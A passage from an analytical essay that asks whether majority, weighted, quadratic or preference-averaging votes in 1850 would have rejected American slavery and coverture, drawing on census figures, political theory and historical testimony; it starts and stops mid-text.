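So a little under 41 percent of white Americans would have had to oppose slavery. The general formula is

white support needed = (1 − B/W) / 2

where B is the number of Black votes and W the number of white votes. Each Black vote against slavery cancels one white vote for it, and opponents of slavery then need half of the white votes that are left.

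The assumption that Black Americans unanimously opposed slavery isn't exactly right, although there is good evidence that enslaved people overwhelmingly wanted to be free. A few free Black people were slaveholders, some of whom had bought their own relatives. *An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census* (Chiswick and Robinson 2025) found 20 free people of color among about 3,000 slaveholders in a one-percent sample. But if one in ten Black Americans had voted for slavery, the share of white Americans needed to reject it would have risen only to about 43 percent. The census also left out most Native Americans, who probably numbered around 400,000. Including them would have raised that share by about one percentage point even if none of them had opposed slavery.

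A bigger problem is that about half the country was under 20, and young children had no opinion about slavery. Counting only people aged 20 or over leaves roughly 9.4 million whites and 1.6 million Black people. A majority of those 11 million would have been 5.5 million, so opponents of slavery would have needed 3.9 million white adults, or about 41.5 percent, in addition to all the Black adults. This threshold is slightly higher than for the whole population because the Black population was slightly younger.

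### Did enough white Americans oppose slavery?

About 13.4 million white people lived outside the slave states. If every white person in the slave states had supported slavery, about 60 percent of whites elsewhere would have had to oppose it to reach a national majority. If one in ten Southern whites had opposed it, 55 percent would have been enough. In a vote limited to the men who could vote at the time, a ban on slavery in the territories would have needed a larger share, about 71 percent of free-state voters.

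Whether white opinion cleared them depends on the grade of rejection. All the election results come from men, and nobody knows how white women, who made up nearly half of the white population, would have voted. Many white women signed antislavery petitions, but those who did were obviously not typical.

**Grade 1, that slavery is wrong in principle, probably would have passed.** Even in Kentucky, white people of most political views called slavery an evil. In the North the feeling was strong enough to split churches. The Methodists, the country's largest Protestant denomination, split after Northern delegates in 1844 told a bishop who had come to own slaves to stop acting as bishop. But many Northerners thought slavery was none of their business, and some Northern ministers defended it from the Bible. A majority of 60 percent seems likely but far from certain, and much of it would have been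 people who thought slavery was bad mainly for whites.

**Grade 2, that slavery should not spread, would also probably have passed.** By 1849 nearly every free-state legislature had endorsed Wilmot's proposal to keep slavery out of the land taken from Mexico. Lincoln won about 54 percent of the free-state vote in 1860 on the same policy, and some who voted against him also wanted the territories to be free. Getting from there to 60 percent doesn't require much more support. Counting the whole population therefore turns a result that was possible among voters into a likely one.

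**Grade 3, abolition where slavery existed, probably would have failed.** It's hard to find 60 percent of Northern whites who wanted it when even the Republicans of 1860 promised to leave slavery alone in the states. That promise may understate support for abolition, because most Northerners believed the Constitution gave Congress no power to bring it about. Someone who believed this might still have said in a survey that slavery should end. But many Northern whites also worried that abolition would break up the Union or that freed people would move north, and a survey wouldn't have removed those worries.

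A milder version would have attracted more white votes. Most Northern states that once had many slaves had abolished slavery gradually, so the idea was familiar. But the mildest plans, like Henry Clay's for Kentucky, freed nobody who was already enslaved and sent the people they did free to Africa. Free Black Americans had been meeting to oppose removal since 1817. Most Black voters might well have rejected such a plan, even though all of them opposed slavery. If they had all rejected it, it would have needed 59 percent of the white vote nationally, compared with 41 percent if they had all supported it. A milder plan could therefore lose more Black votes than it gained white ones, so a designer can't assume that everyone against slavery would support any proposal to end it.

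**Grade 4, legal equality, would have failed clearly.** The best result for equal suffrage in New York before the Civil War was 37 percent, in 1860. If white people outside the slave states had supported equality at that rate, no white Southerners had supported it, and every Black American had, supporters would have numbered about 8.6 million, or 37 percent of the population. For a majority, Northern white women would have had to be far more egalitarian than Northern white men.

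So under a rule that gave everyone one vote, the country would probably have condemned slavery and stopped it from spreading, but left 3.2 million people enslaved. That is better than what the voters of 1850 did. It still falls far short of today's judgment because Black Americans were less than one-sixth of the population.

### What if the slave states had voted alone?

In the slave states alone, opponents of slavery would have needed a much smaller share of white people for a majority. Those states had about 6.18 million white people, 236,000 free Black people and 3.2 million slaves. By the same method, 22 percent of the white population would have been enough, or about 23 percent if only adults counted.

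That looks achievable at first. Chiswick and Robinson calculate that 26.6 percent of free people in the South lived in a household with a slaveholder. If everyone in those households had supported slavery, a majority against it would have needed about three in ten of the remaining free whites. Those whites had no slaves to lose, and some competed for work with unpaid enslaved workers.

Kentucky's 1849 election is a reason to doubt that counting everyone in the slave states would have produced a verdict for abolition. Most white voters there owned no slaves, yet candidates who asked for much less than abolition lost almost everywhere. Voting aloud and a shortage of candidates probably hid some of their support. But Kentucky was one of the slave states where white people had criticized slavery most openly, and 22 percent support among white people would have been unlikely in Georgia or Alabama.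 A verdict for abolition across the slave states is possible, but the evidence is too weak to say more.

Going down to single states produces a stranger result. Each row of this table assumes that all Black residents opposed slavery.

| Who votes | Black share of population | White support needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Massachusetts | 1% | just under 50% |
| Missouri | 13% | 42% |
| United States | 16% | 41% |
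| Kentucky | 22% | 35% |
| All slave states | 36% | 22% |
| Louisiana | 51% | none |
| Mississippi | 51% | none |
| South Carolina | 59% | none |

Slaves alone were a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi. In Louisiana they were about 47 percent of the population, and free Black residents brought the total to just over half. If each state had decided for itself and everyone in it had voted, Black votes alone would have ended slavery in these three states, which were among the most committed to keeping it. Missouri, where slavery was much less important, might have kept it.

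The full 1850 census counted 309,878 enslaved people in Mississippi, according to *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860*, and 296,648 free people. Chiswick and Robinson describe South Carolina as the only state where enslaved people outnumbered free ones because they worked from the one-percent sample, which has 1,914 enslaved Mississippians and 2,810 free ones. One percent of 309,878 is about 3,100, so the sample is missing more than a third of the enslaved people it should contain. It links them to slaveholders recorded in a separate census of free people, and failed links may account for the shortage. The full count is the better guide, but it shows that enslaved Mississippians outnumbered free ones by only about 13,000, and counting only adults could have widened or erased that margin.

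### Who should decide: a state, a nation or the world?

A designer who chooses majority rule must still choose which population to count. Slavery's defenders argued that each state should decide the question for itself. They could safely say this in 1850 because only free men voted. If everyone had voted, the same principle would have abolished slavery in South Carolina, even though that state's politicians were the most insistent on it.

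But under state-by-state voting, an owner who saw abolition coming could have sold people to a state that hadn't voted for it. Some Northern owners had done this while their states were phasing slavery out. Abolition in Mississippi might have freed some people but led owners to sell many others to Texas.

There were good reasons to treat slavery as a national question instead. The Fugitive Slave Act required ordinary citizens in the free states to help catch runaways if asked, and Congress governed the territories, where much of the political fight over slavery was taking place. But moving the decision from South Carolina to the whole nation would have reduced the vote share of Black people, who had the most at stake, from 59 percent to 16 percent.

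A designer who gives everyone a vote just because they are people can't easily exclude those outside the United States either, such as residents of Canton or Lagos. The world had roughly 1.2 billion inhabitants in 1850, and enslaved Americans were about 0.3 percent of them. Their votes would have had almost no effect on the result, which would have depended on what everyone else thought of slavery.

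### Where slavery and serfdom were legal in 1850

Much of the world still allowed some people to own others or to hold them in hereditary bondage. The most common form of bondage in eastern Europe was serfdom, in which peasants belonged to an estate and owed its landlord labor or payments. Russian serfdom came close to slavery, because landlords could flog their serfs, send them to the army and sell them.

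The populations in this table are rough estimates, since many of these places had never held a census. The table leaves out many smaller countries.

| Place | Rough population | Law in 1850 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | over 400 million | Slavery legal, though slaves were a small share of the people |
| India | over 200 million | British-run courts stopped recognizing slavery in 1843; owning a slave became a crime only in the 1860s |
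| Sub-Saharan Africa | perhaps 100 million | Slavery legal in many states; the Sokoto Caliphate in West Africa probably had over a million slaves |
| Russian Empire | 70 million | Serfdom legal; private landlords held over 20 million serfs |
| Ottoman Empire | 35 million | Slavery legal |
| United States | 23 million | Slavery legal in 15 of 31 states |
| Brazil | 7 to 8 million | Slavery legal |
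| Cuba and Puerto Rico | 1.5 million | Slavery legal under Spanish rule |
| Austrian Empire | over 35 million | Serfdom ended in 1848 |
| France | 36 million | Slavery ended in its colonies in 1848 |
| Britain and Ireland | 27 million | Slavery ended in most of the empire between 1834 and 1838 |
| Prussia | 16 million | Serfdom ended in stages from 1807 |
| Mexico | 7 to 8 million | Slavery ended in 1829 |

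Several smaller countries had also abolished slavery. Haiti's slaves freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. Chile ended slavery in 1823, the Central American republics in 1824 and Uruguay in the 1840s. Tunisia's ruler abolished it in 1846. The Netherlands and Portugal had not yet abolished it in their colonies.

### One vote per country or one per person

A designer who could not survey the world might have used each country's law as a stand-in for its people's opinion. The answer would then have depended heavily on whether he counted countries or people.

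Haiti, Mexico, Chile, Uruguay and the five Central American republics had all abolished slavery. Together they had about 12 million inhabitants. Slavery would lose by nine to one if those nine countries and China each got one vote, but it would win by more than thirty to one if every person in the ten countries got one vote, because China had far more people.

Even without India, more than half the world's people lived in places where slavery or serfdom was legal in 1850, so a count of people by their country's law would have upheld both practices. A count of countries could have gone either way, depending on what the designer accepted as a country. Treating the more than thirty German states as separate countries would have added a large bloc of votes against slavery. Africa also had a great many independent states, and nobody had a complete list of them.

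### Why a country's law says little about what its people thought

Neither of those counts would have measured opinion very well. China's emperor didn't consult the country's several hundred million villagers about whether slavery should be legal. Russia's law supported serfdom, but roughly a third of its people were private serfs, and it would be absurd to count them as supporting it. Laws could also change without much change in public opinion. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and a new republican government abolished it again in 1848, but French opinion surely didn't reverse itself both times.

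Britain is a better case for treating law as evidence of opinion. Only a minority of British men could vote when Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, but petitions against slavery that year carried more than a million signatures, in a country of about 24 million people. Abolition was clearly popular in Britain, but that doesn't show what people in the rest of the empire thought. The white planters who dominated Jamaica's assembly strongly opposed abolition, and the enslaved majority, who had risen in a huge revolt in 1831, had no seats in it.

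Rael writes that Britain, France, Denmark and the Netherlands ended colonial slavery "with the strokes of imperial pens". That is roughly right about the legal procedure, but it leaves out what led to some of the decisions. In 1848, the governor of the Danish West Indies announced emancipation only after thousands of enslaved people had gathered on St. Croix to demand it. Their protest is much better evidence of what the islands' people wanted than the Danish law that followed.

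India has the greatest effect on any world count. The governor-general and his council, a small group of British officials who answered to a trading company in London and whom Indians had not elected, made the rule that India's courts would no longer recognize slavery. Counting India as 200 million votes against slavery would treat the opinion of those few officials as the opinion of everyone they ruled, much as the three-fifths clause gave South Carolina's free men extra representation for the people they enslaved. The officials were right about slavery, but Indians held many different views about it, as did the Indian rulers who governed large parts of the country.

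A real count of world opinion would have required knowing what people thought, and there is no evidence of what most of them thought. China and India alone had about half the world's population. A Chinese or Indian villager's answer to a question about slavery might also have depended on whether he pictured a Mississippi cotton field or a servant in a neighbor's house.

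## Would giving more weight to those affected have rejected slavery?

If every American had had one vote, an Ohio farmer who had never met a slave would have had as much say over slavery as a woman whose owner could sell her children. That seems unfair to the woman, because the result would have changed little in the farmer's life. Political theorists call the idea behind this complaint the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, say that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, start from a stricter version that could deny the farmer a vote, because it gives a person a say if and only if the decision affects her interests.

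Slaveholders could also appeal to the principle of giving more weight to those affected. They often told New Englanders that slavery was none of their business. A designer using the principle in 1850 would therefore have had to decide whom slavery affected.

### How far the principle reaches

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle covers almost everyone. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) explains that his argument starts from a puzzle about timing. Whom a decision affects often depends on what is decided. Suppose Congress could spend a sum of money either on buying the freedom of people enslaved in Washington or on building a lighthouse. If it buys their freedom, sailors are no worse off than before, so in one sense the decision hasn't affected them, even though they clearly had a stake in it.

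Goodin concluded that everyone whom any possible decision could affect should get a vote. This includes nearly everybody, because a dollar or an hour spent on one thing could have gone to almost anything else. He accepted that this would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", while admitting that it was impractical. His later essay, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, applies the principle to people anywhere whom a state's policy significantly affects. He also dates recognizably modern globalization to the nineteenth century at the latest, so someone designing a vote in 1850 could not have assumed that slavery's effects stopped at the border.

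### Three definitions of the affected

The narrowest plausible definition of those affected includes enslaved people and the households that held them. By Chiswick and Robinson's figures, there were 3.2 million enslaved people, and about 1.7 million free people lived in slaveholding households. Even if everyone in those households had voted to keep slavery, abolition would have won by 65 percent to 35.

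Counting whole households makes sense because wives and children had a stake in slavery too. Parents gave enslaved people to their daughters as birthday presents, and some of the slaveholders in the census were one year old. If the slaveholding side had included only the listed slaveholders, it would have lost by more than ten to one.

The national result is fairly robust. The published census counted about 347,000 slaveholders, somewhat more than the sample implies, but scaling up the households to match still leaves enslaved people with 62 percent. Counting only adults gives them about 63 percent. But the result could be much closer in a single state. Kentucky had 12.3 percent of the sample's slaveholders but less than 7 percent of the country's slaves, because most holdings there were small. If its slaveholding households were of average size, they contained about 210,000 people. The 1850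 census counted 210,981 enslaved Kentuckians, so a vote there would have been nearly a tie.

This definition also leaves out many people whom slavery affected. Free Black Southerners had enslaved relatives and risked being kidnapped into slavery. White laborers competed with enslaved ones. About 7.5 percent of enslaved workers were hired out at any given time, so a family could depend on slave labor without owning anyone. A second definition would therefore include everyone who lived in the slave states.

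That is the same electorate as in a vote of the slave states alone. Enslaved people would have been only a third of it, and abolition would have had trouble winning the support it needed from 22 percent of white people.

A third definition counts people with an economic stake in cotton. Chiswick and Robinson cite an estimate that close to 60 percent of slaves worked in some part of cotton production, which would be about 1.9 million people in 1850. Cotton mills employed roughly 330,000 people in Britain and 92,000 in the United States. If only these workers had counted, the enslaved would have had a large majority. But merchants, shipowners and the mill workers' families also depended on cotton, and hundreds of millions of people wore it.

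It's hard to say how all those people would have voted. A Manchester weaver needed cheap cotton, and his wages didn't depend on who picked it. By about 1880 American farms were growing more cotton without slavery than they had with it. But nobody in Manchester could have known that in 1850, and sugar production in Jamaica had fallen sharply after emancipation. Many people might have voted for slavery to avoid risking the cotton supply.

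| Who counts as affected | Rough number | Enslaved people's share | Result for abolition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enslaved people and slaveholding households | 4.9 million | 65% | Wins |
| Everyone in the slave states | 9.6 million | 33% | Probably loses |
| Everyone who produced or used cotton | Hundreds of millions | 1% or less | Unknown |

Only the first definition clearly reverses white voters' verdict. The cotton definition also has the odd result of giving a vote to a shirt buyer in Hamburg but not to an enslaved tobacco worker in Virginia.

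Angell and Huseby suggest another way to narrow the group. They assume that any reasonable version of the principle must ignore offensive interests, such as an interest in harming other people. If a slaveholder's interest in owning people counts as offensive, his household loses its votes and abolition passes almost unanimously. But then the designer has decided that slavery is wrong before anyone votes, so the vote adds nothing to that judgment.

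### Would unaffected voters have cancelled out?

Goodin thought people unaffected by a decision need not be excluded, because with no interest at stake they would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. About 17.8 million white Americans lived outside slaveholding households. If each of them had tossed a coin, the two sides would almost certainly have finished within 10,000 votes of each other. The 3.6 million Black Americans would then have easily outvoted the 1.7 million people in slaveholding households.

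Lagerspetz replies that when a matter barely affects people, they vote on trivial interests, mistaken beliefs and old prejudices rather than at random. He imagines a decision that affects a thousand people but not a million others, all with equal votes, and points out that the million can decide the outcome for the thousand.

Kentucky's 1849 election supports Lagerspetz's argument, since most voters there owned no slaves. Nationally, slavery would have survived if a little over 55 percent of white people outside slaveholding households had supported it, so unaffected voters could have decided the result without being close to unanimous.

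### What enslaved people wanted

These results assume that enslaved people wanted slavery to end. Slaveholders often claimed that their slaves were content, and asking the slaves would not have settled the matter. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838, explained why in his 1845 autobiography. A man enslaved by Edward Lloyd, one of the state's richest planters, met a white stranger on the road who asked whether Lloyd treated him well. The man said no. The stranger was Lloyd, who owned so many people that some didn't recognize him, and a few weeks later the man was sold to a Georgia trader. Douglass wrote that slaves who heard such stories almost always said they were content when asked.

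Before the Civil War, dozens of former slaves published accounts of their lives that describe a strong desire for freedom. But these writers had already left slavery, and abolitionists helped publish many of the books, so the accounts are not a random sample of slaves' views. What slaves did when they had a chance to leave is better evidence.

**Escape.** The 1850 census reported 1,011 slaves who had escaped within the year and not been recovered, or about one in 3,200. The figure relied on owners' reports and left out people who were caught or came back. The historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger estimate that tens of thousands ran away each year, mostly for short periods. The low census figure also doesn't prove that nearly everyone was content, as a defender of slavery could have claimed, because someone in central Alabama was hundreds of miles from the nearest free state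 and would usually have had to leave family behind.

Some enslaved people earned money in their spare time and used it to buy their freedom. John Cox, a Baptist pastor in Savannah, bought his in 1849 for $1,100, several years' wages for a free laborer. The law gave Cox no right to the money, so his owner could have kept it without freeing him.

**Wartime escape.** During the Civil War, roughly half a million people left their owners and reached Union lines, about one in eight of those enslaved when the war began. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, most of them former slaves. Far more people escaped once the war made it easier, which suggests that few had escaped before because it was so hard, not because they were content to stay.

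### The Savannah meeting

The most direct testimony comes from a meeting in Savannah on January 12, 1865, three weeks after the Union army took the city. Secretary of War Edwin Stanton and General William Sherman asked twenty Black ministers and church officers about their people's future. According to the *Minutes of an Interview Between the Colored Ministers and Church Officers*, nine had been slaves until the army arrived, three had bought their freedom, three had been freed in their owners' wills, and five were born free.

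The group chose Garrison Frazier, a 67-year-old Baptist minister, to speak for them. About eight years earlier he had bought his and his wife's freedom for $1,000 in gold and silver. Frazier defined slavery as "receiving by irresistible power the work of another man, and not by his consent". He said freedom meant being able to "reap the fruit of our own labor". He asked for land that freed people could work and eventually buy, which went beyond the legal equality of grade 4. Few white opponents of slavery had proposed anything like this in 1850.

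Stanton and Sherman also asked Frazier how he could know what people outside the city thought. He said he had talked with many of them during his ministry, and that thousands had followed the Union army despite the hardship, more than he had expected. He knew of only two Black men who had left with the Confederates, and said they had done so because they had helped the Confederates and feared what would happen if they stayed.

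Twenty church leaders in one city were not typical of four million people, and they were speaking to officials of the army that controlled Savannah. But they didn't all give the same answers or praise the officials. James Lynch, a young Methodist minister, disagreed with Frazier about whether Black people should live apart from whites. He also declined to join the others in praising Sherman, saying he didn't know him well enough, a reserve that no slave could safely have shown about an owner.

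### Free people who asked to become slaves

Defenders of slavery could point to free Black people who had asked to be enslaved. Virginia set up a general procedure for this in 1856, and six other states did the same before the Civil War. *Nominal Slavery, Free People of Colour and Enslavement Requests* (West 2020) found 143 such petitions across the South. The historian Ted Maris-Wolf found 110 petitioners in Virginia's county courts. About 250,000 free Black people lived in the South in 1860, or roughly 1,750 for each petition West found.

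Even these few petitions don't show that anyone preferred slavery to freedom, because the petitioners were often choosing between slavery and losing their families. *Petitions for Re-enslavement*, a collection of the Virginia records, notes that an 1806 law required freed people to leave the state within twelve months, and that many petitioners chose an owner who held their husband, wife or another relative. Arkansas went further in 1859 and ordered all free Black people to leave by January 1, 1860, unless they chose a master. Georgia let Augusta enslave free Black people for breaking any city ordinance, according to *Choosing To Become a Slave* (2011).

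Walker Fitch, a 21-year-old laborer in Virginia, petitioned in 1861 to become the slave of Michael Harman, who owned Fitch's wife and children. The petition describes Fitch as "weary of freedom". West points out that the whole document is in Harman's handwriting, and Harman stood to gain a young worker. Fitch may still have wanted the arrangement, since it would have let him live with his family. But he would presumably have preferred that they all be free, which no court offered him.

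Slaveholders' behavior also casts doubt on their claim. They paid for patrols, made slaves carry passes, and pressed Congress for a stronger fugitive slave law. They would have had little reason to do this if their slaves had wanted to stay.

### How much extra weight would have been enough?

A designer could keep everyone's vote and make some votes heavier. Suppose each Black American's vote counted *k* times, each white American's vote counted once, and all Black Americans opposed slavery. Let *a* be the share of white Americans who also opposed it, with *W* white votes and *B* Black votes. Slavery then loses when

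*kB* + *aW* > (1 − *a*)*W*

Subtracting *aW* from both sides and dividing by *B* gives

*k* > (*W*/*B*)(1 − 2*a*) = 5.37(1 − 2*a*)

The 1850 census counted 5.37 white people for each Black person. So even if every white American had supported slavery, counting each Black American's opposition 5.4 times would have been enough to reject it.

That calculation gave slaveholders no extra weight, although the decision affected them too. If everyone in a slaveholding household had the same extra weight as Black voters and supported slavery, the formula would become about 9.2(1 − 2*a*), where *a* is now the share of all other white people who opposed slavery. The table compares the two calculations.

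| White opposition to slavery (*a*) | Weight needed if only Black votes are heavier | Weight needed if slaveholding households' votes are heavier too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Treating slaveholders as equally affected nearly doubles the weight needed, but abolition can still win because there were about twice as many Black Americans as people in slaveholding households.

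Nobody knows what *a* was for abolition, but New York's votes on equal suffrage in 1846 and 1860 allow a rough estimate of *a* for suffrage. If white people in all the free states had voted as New York did, and no white Southerner had supported equality, *a* would have been about 19 percent in 1846 and 25 percent in 1860. With no extra weight for slaveholders, equality would then have needed a weight of 3.3 using the 1846 figure, or 2.7 using the 1860 figure. Almost everyone who wanted legal equality presumably wanted abolition too, so abolition should have needed no more weight than equality did.

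A fairly small weight would therefore have produced both of the higher grades. But a designer needs a reason to choose 3.3 other than that it gives the right answer.

### Weighting votes by what is at stake

Angell and Huseby argue that the weight of someone's vote should be proportional to how much the decision affects them. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one. If votes are weighted by how much each person has at stake, all three pass, and each person gets their way on the decision that matters most to them. Angell and Huseby base this view on autonomy, the idea that people should be able to shape their own lives.

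On this view a weight of five looks low. Slavery determined where a person lived, what work she did, whether she kept her children and whether anyone could beat her. The Ohio farmer might have worried about cotton prices or freed people moving north, but it's hard to see how his stake could have been even a fifth as large.

A planter is a harder case, because abolition could have cost him most of his fortune. On the eve of the Civil War, the market value of all slaves was between $3.1 billion and $3.6 billion, according to an estimate that Chiswick and Robinson cite. In response to a similar worry about the rich, Angell and Huseby argue that a large sum of money doesn't necessarily mean a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. After abolition, a planter would have been poorer but still free. That is a good reason to give him less weight than the people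 he enslaved, though it doesn't establish how much less.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose weighting votes by how far people fall short of what justice entitles them to. This would have given enslaved people enormous weight. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and that this rule settles the disagreement for them in advance. Their objection is especially serious here because the vote was supposed to decide whether slavery was unjust.

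### Letting voters set their own weights

A designer could avoid judging anyone's stake by asking people how strongly they felt. An enslaved woman might have said ten out of ten and the Ohio farmer two, giving her five times his weight. But people would face no penalty for exaggerating, so the farmer could also have said ten if he wanted his side to win, and planters certainly would have.

Limiting each person's total votes discourages exaggeration. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. An enslaved person could use all of it on slavery. A white voter who divided his equally among slavery, the tariff, banking, land and schools would use only a fifth of it on slavery, so the enslaved person's vote on slavery would count five times as much as his. With that weighting, 10 percent white support would have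 been enough to end slavery.

Quadratic voting gives each person a budget of credits, and spending *v* credits on an issue buys √*v* votes (*Fair Decisions through Plurality*, 2025). Two votes therefore cost four credits, and ten cost a hundred. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes the argument for this rule, which is that rational voters will reveal how much they care about an issue because they have to give up votes on others.

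With 100 credits each, an enslaved person who spent everything on slavery would have cast ten votes. A white voter who spread his credits evenly over five issues would have spent 20 on slavery and cast about 4.5 votes. That makes *k* about 2.2, compared with five under the plain budget. In general, spreading credits evenly over *n* issues gives *k* = √*n*. To reach the weight of 4.3 needed at 10 percent white support, white voters would have had to spread their credits over 19 issues, which seems like a lot. At 30 percent support, five issues would have been enough.

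This case is favorable to rejecting slavery because it leaves out slaveholders, who would also have spent all their credits on the issue. If slaveholding households did so and 30 percent of other whites opposed slavery, the vote would have rejected slavery only if whites outside those households spread their credits across at least 14 issues. Many Northerners who wanted to protect the Union, or to keep Black people from moving north, would also have spent heavily in favor of slavery. Committed white abolitionists would have spent heavily against it, but they were few.

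*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) proves that quadratic voting is safe from the tyranny of the majority, but only in the sense that an option that at least half of voters rank first isn't guaranteed to win. A minority with intense preferences can therefore beat a majority, but in 1850 such minorities included the slaveholders.

### Why not use money?

Some versions of quadratic voting let people buy votes with money. Under such a rule in 1850, a planter could have bought 100 votes for $10,000, while someone with no money would have had none. Enslaved people could not legally own property, so the rule would have given the least influence to the people with the most at stake. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* recommends giving everyone equal credits to remove the effect of differences in wealth.

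The problem applies to any measure based on willingness to pay, which economists often use to estimate how much people value something. Cox's $1,100 shows he valued his freedom very highly, but someone who couldn't raise a dollar may have wanted it just as much. Asking how much people would accept to become slaves would have given a very different answer, since most free people wouldn't have agreed at any price.

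Governments made the same mistake when they did pay to end slavery. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, it set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders and nothing to compensate the people they had enslaved for years of unpaid work.

### What averaging does to a minority

Some AI researchers have proposed combining people's moral priorities without putting each question to a vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, used data from the Moral Machine, a website where about 1.3 million people had made more than 18 million choices about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should save. The researchers estimated each person's priorities as a list of numbers, one for each feature of a choice, such as how many people would die. They averaged these lists, and the system would choose whichever option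 scored higher on the averaged list.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what this averaging does when a majority and a minority have different priorities. They assumed that everyone within a group agrees. They also required the squares of the numbers on each list to add up to one, so nobody could gain influence just by making all their numbers bigger. As with the credit budget in quadratic voting, putting more weight on one thing leaves less for the others.

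In this model, the minority wins a dispute only if it cares more strongly than the majority by a factor greater than the ratio of their sizes. In 1850 there were 5.37 white Americans for every Black American, and 5.37 is also the weight needed to end slavery when no white person opposes slavery. Averaging therefore takes some account of how strongly people care, but the minority wins mainly on questions the majority hardly cares about.

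Feffer and colleagues found that when preferences are averaged, a minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and that it wins even less as the groups disagree more. Black Americans were 15.7 percent of the population. If Black and white Americans had disagreed on half of all choices, the model implies that Black Americans would have won 11.7 percent of the disputes. If the groups had disagreed on five-sixths of all choices, Black Americans would have needed more protection but won only 4.2 percent.

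Those figures assume that everyone reports their priorities honestly. Feffer and colleagues also considered what happens if people misreport them to get their way. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its priorities in the opposite direction until the average matches its true priorities. In any stable outcome, where neither group could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With the population shares of 1850, such an outcome would exist unless the two groups disagreed on more than about 94 percent of choices.

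One alternative to averaging takes the median of each number instead of the mean, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another picks one person at random and follows that person's views. People have no reason to lie under this rule, and a minority can expect to win in proportion to its size. If all Black Americans and one in ten white Americans had opposed slavery in 1850, a random draw would have had about a 24 percent chance of ending it, compared with no chance under an ordinary majority vote. Critics object that random choice leaves too much to chance. In this example, there would have been a 76 percent chance that one person's opinion kept 3.2 million people enslaved.

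## Would any count of opinion have rejected coverture?

Counting everyone's opinion in 1850 would probably not have abolished slavery, because Black Americans were too small a minority. Women were almost half the population, so they could have voted coverture down nearly on their own if they had agreed with each other. But there is much less evidence that wives wanted to end coverture than that enslaved people wanted to end slavery. Men were already removing parts of coverture by ordinary majority vote, mostly for reasons that had little to do with equality.

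### The married women's property acts

Almost every state and territory passed a married women's property act between 1835 and 1850, protecting some of a wife's property, according to *The Oregon Donation Act of 1850*, a legal history article. Only men voted for the legislators who passed these acts, so the acts are fairly good evidence of what a majority of voters would accept.

Mississippi's act of 1839 is the best known of the early married women's property acts, although The Legal Genealogist points to one that Arkansas Territory passed in 1835. *Betsy Love and the Mississippi Married Women's Property Act of 1839* (Howe 2005) traces Mississippi's act to a lawsuit involving Betsy Love, a Chickasaw woman whose husband was in debt. His creditors wanted a slave whom Love regarded as hers, and she argued that a Chickasaw wife's property stayed her own. Mississippi's highest court ruled for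 her in 1837, though MPB's *Mississippi* (2017) mistakenly attributes the ruling to the U.S. Supreme Court.

Four of the five sections in the Mississippi Legislature's *An Act for the Protection and Preservation of the Rights and Property of Married Women* are about slaves. A wife kept legal title to slaves she brought to the marriage or later inherited. Her husband's creditors could not take them, and he could not sell them without her signature. But he still controlled them, directed their work and kept whatever they produced. The act did nothing for the enslaved people, except perhaps make it less likely that a sheriff would auction them to pay a husband's debts.

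Chiswick and Robinson note that other slave states also relaxed coverture for this kind of property. Even so, the 1850 census listed about 90 percent of enslaved people under free men. The census probably understates what women owned, because census takers recorded whoever was using a slave's labor, who might not have been the legal owner.

The *New York Married Women's Property Act* of 1848 went further. A woman who married kept the property she already owned, and the rent and profits from it, "as if she were a single female". Her husband could not dispose of it, and his creditors could not seize it. Women who were already married got the same protection, except against debts their husbands already had. The act left a wife's wages with her husband and gave her no new claim to her children.

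### Creditors or equality?

The timing suggests that debt was a major reason for these laws. Financial panics in 1837 and 1839 bankrupted many families, and Macmillan's *Seeking the American Promise*, a history textbook, says the panics changed the minds of legislators who had opposed letting wives own property. By 1848, eighteen states had passed such laws.

The content of the acts is better evidence. A legislator who cared only about creditors would have protected a wife's property from her husband's debts and left him in charge of it. One who cared about equality would also have dealt with her wages, contracts and children. Mississippi's act fits the first description almost exactly. *The Oregon Donation Act of 1850* describes most of the acts in similar terms and calls their effect on coverture slight. New York's act fits neither description, because it took away the husband's control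 of the property but left him his wife's wages.

Individual legislators had their own reasons for supporting wives' property rights. George Geddes, a New York state senator who helped pass the 1848 act, later explained that he had been in poor health and wanted to protect what he would leave to his young daughter. At California's constitutional convention in 1849, Henry Halleck, a bachelor, urged the other bachelors to support separate property for wives because it would attract rich women to the state. Records published by the Quill Project show that Minnesota delegates discussing a similar clause in 1857 also protected husbands, adding that a husband would not be liable for debts his wife had run up before the wedding.

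*History of Woman Suffrage* (1881), edited by Elizabeth Cady Stanton, Susan B. Anthony and Matilda Joslyn Gage, also attributes much of the men's support to self-interest. Fathers wanted to protect their daughters' inheritances from bad husbands, and businessmen wanted to keep some property out of their creditors' reach. This is a notable concession, because all three editors were leaders of the women's movement and had good reason to credit it. But they also called women's demand for political rights the chief influence on the changes in the law. Both explanations could be true, since legislators with selfish reasons to act may still have needed someone to keep raising the subject.

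The table compares four laws with the grades of rejection for coverture.

| Law | Her property (grade 1) | Her earnings (grade 2) | Contracts, lawsuits and children (grade 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
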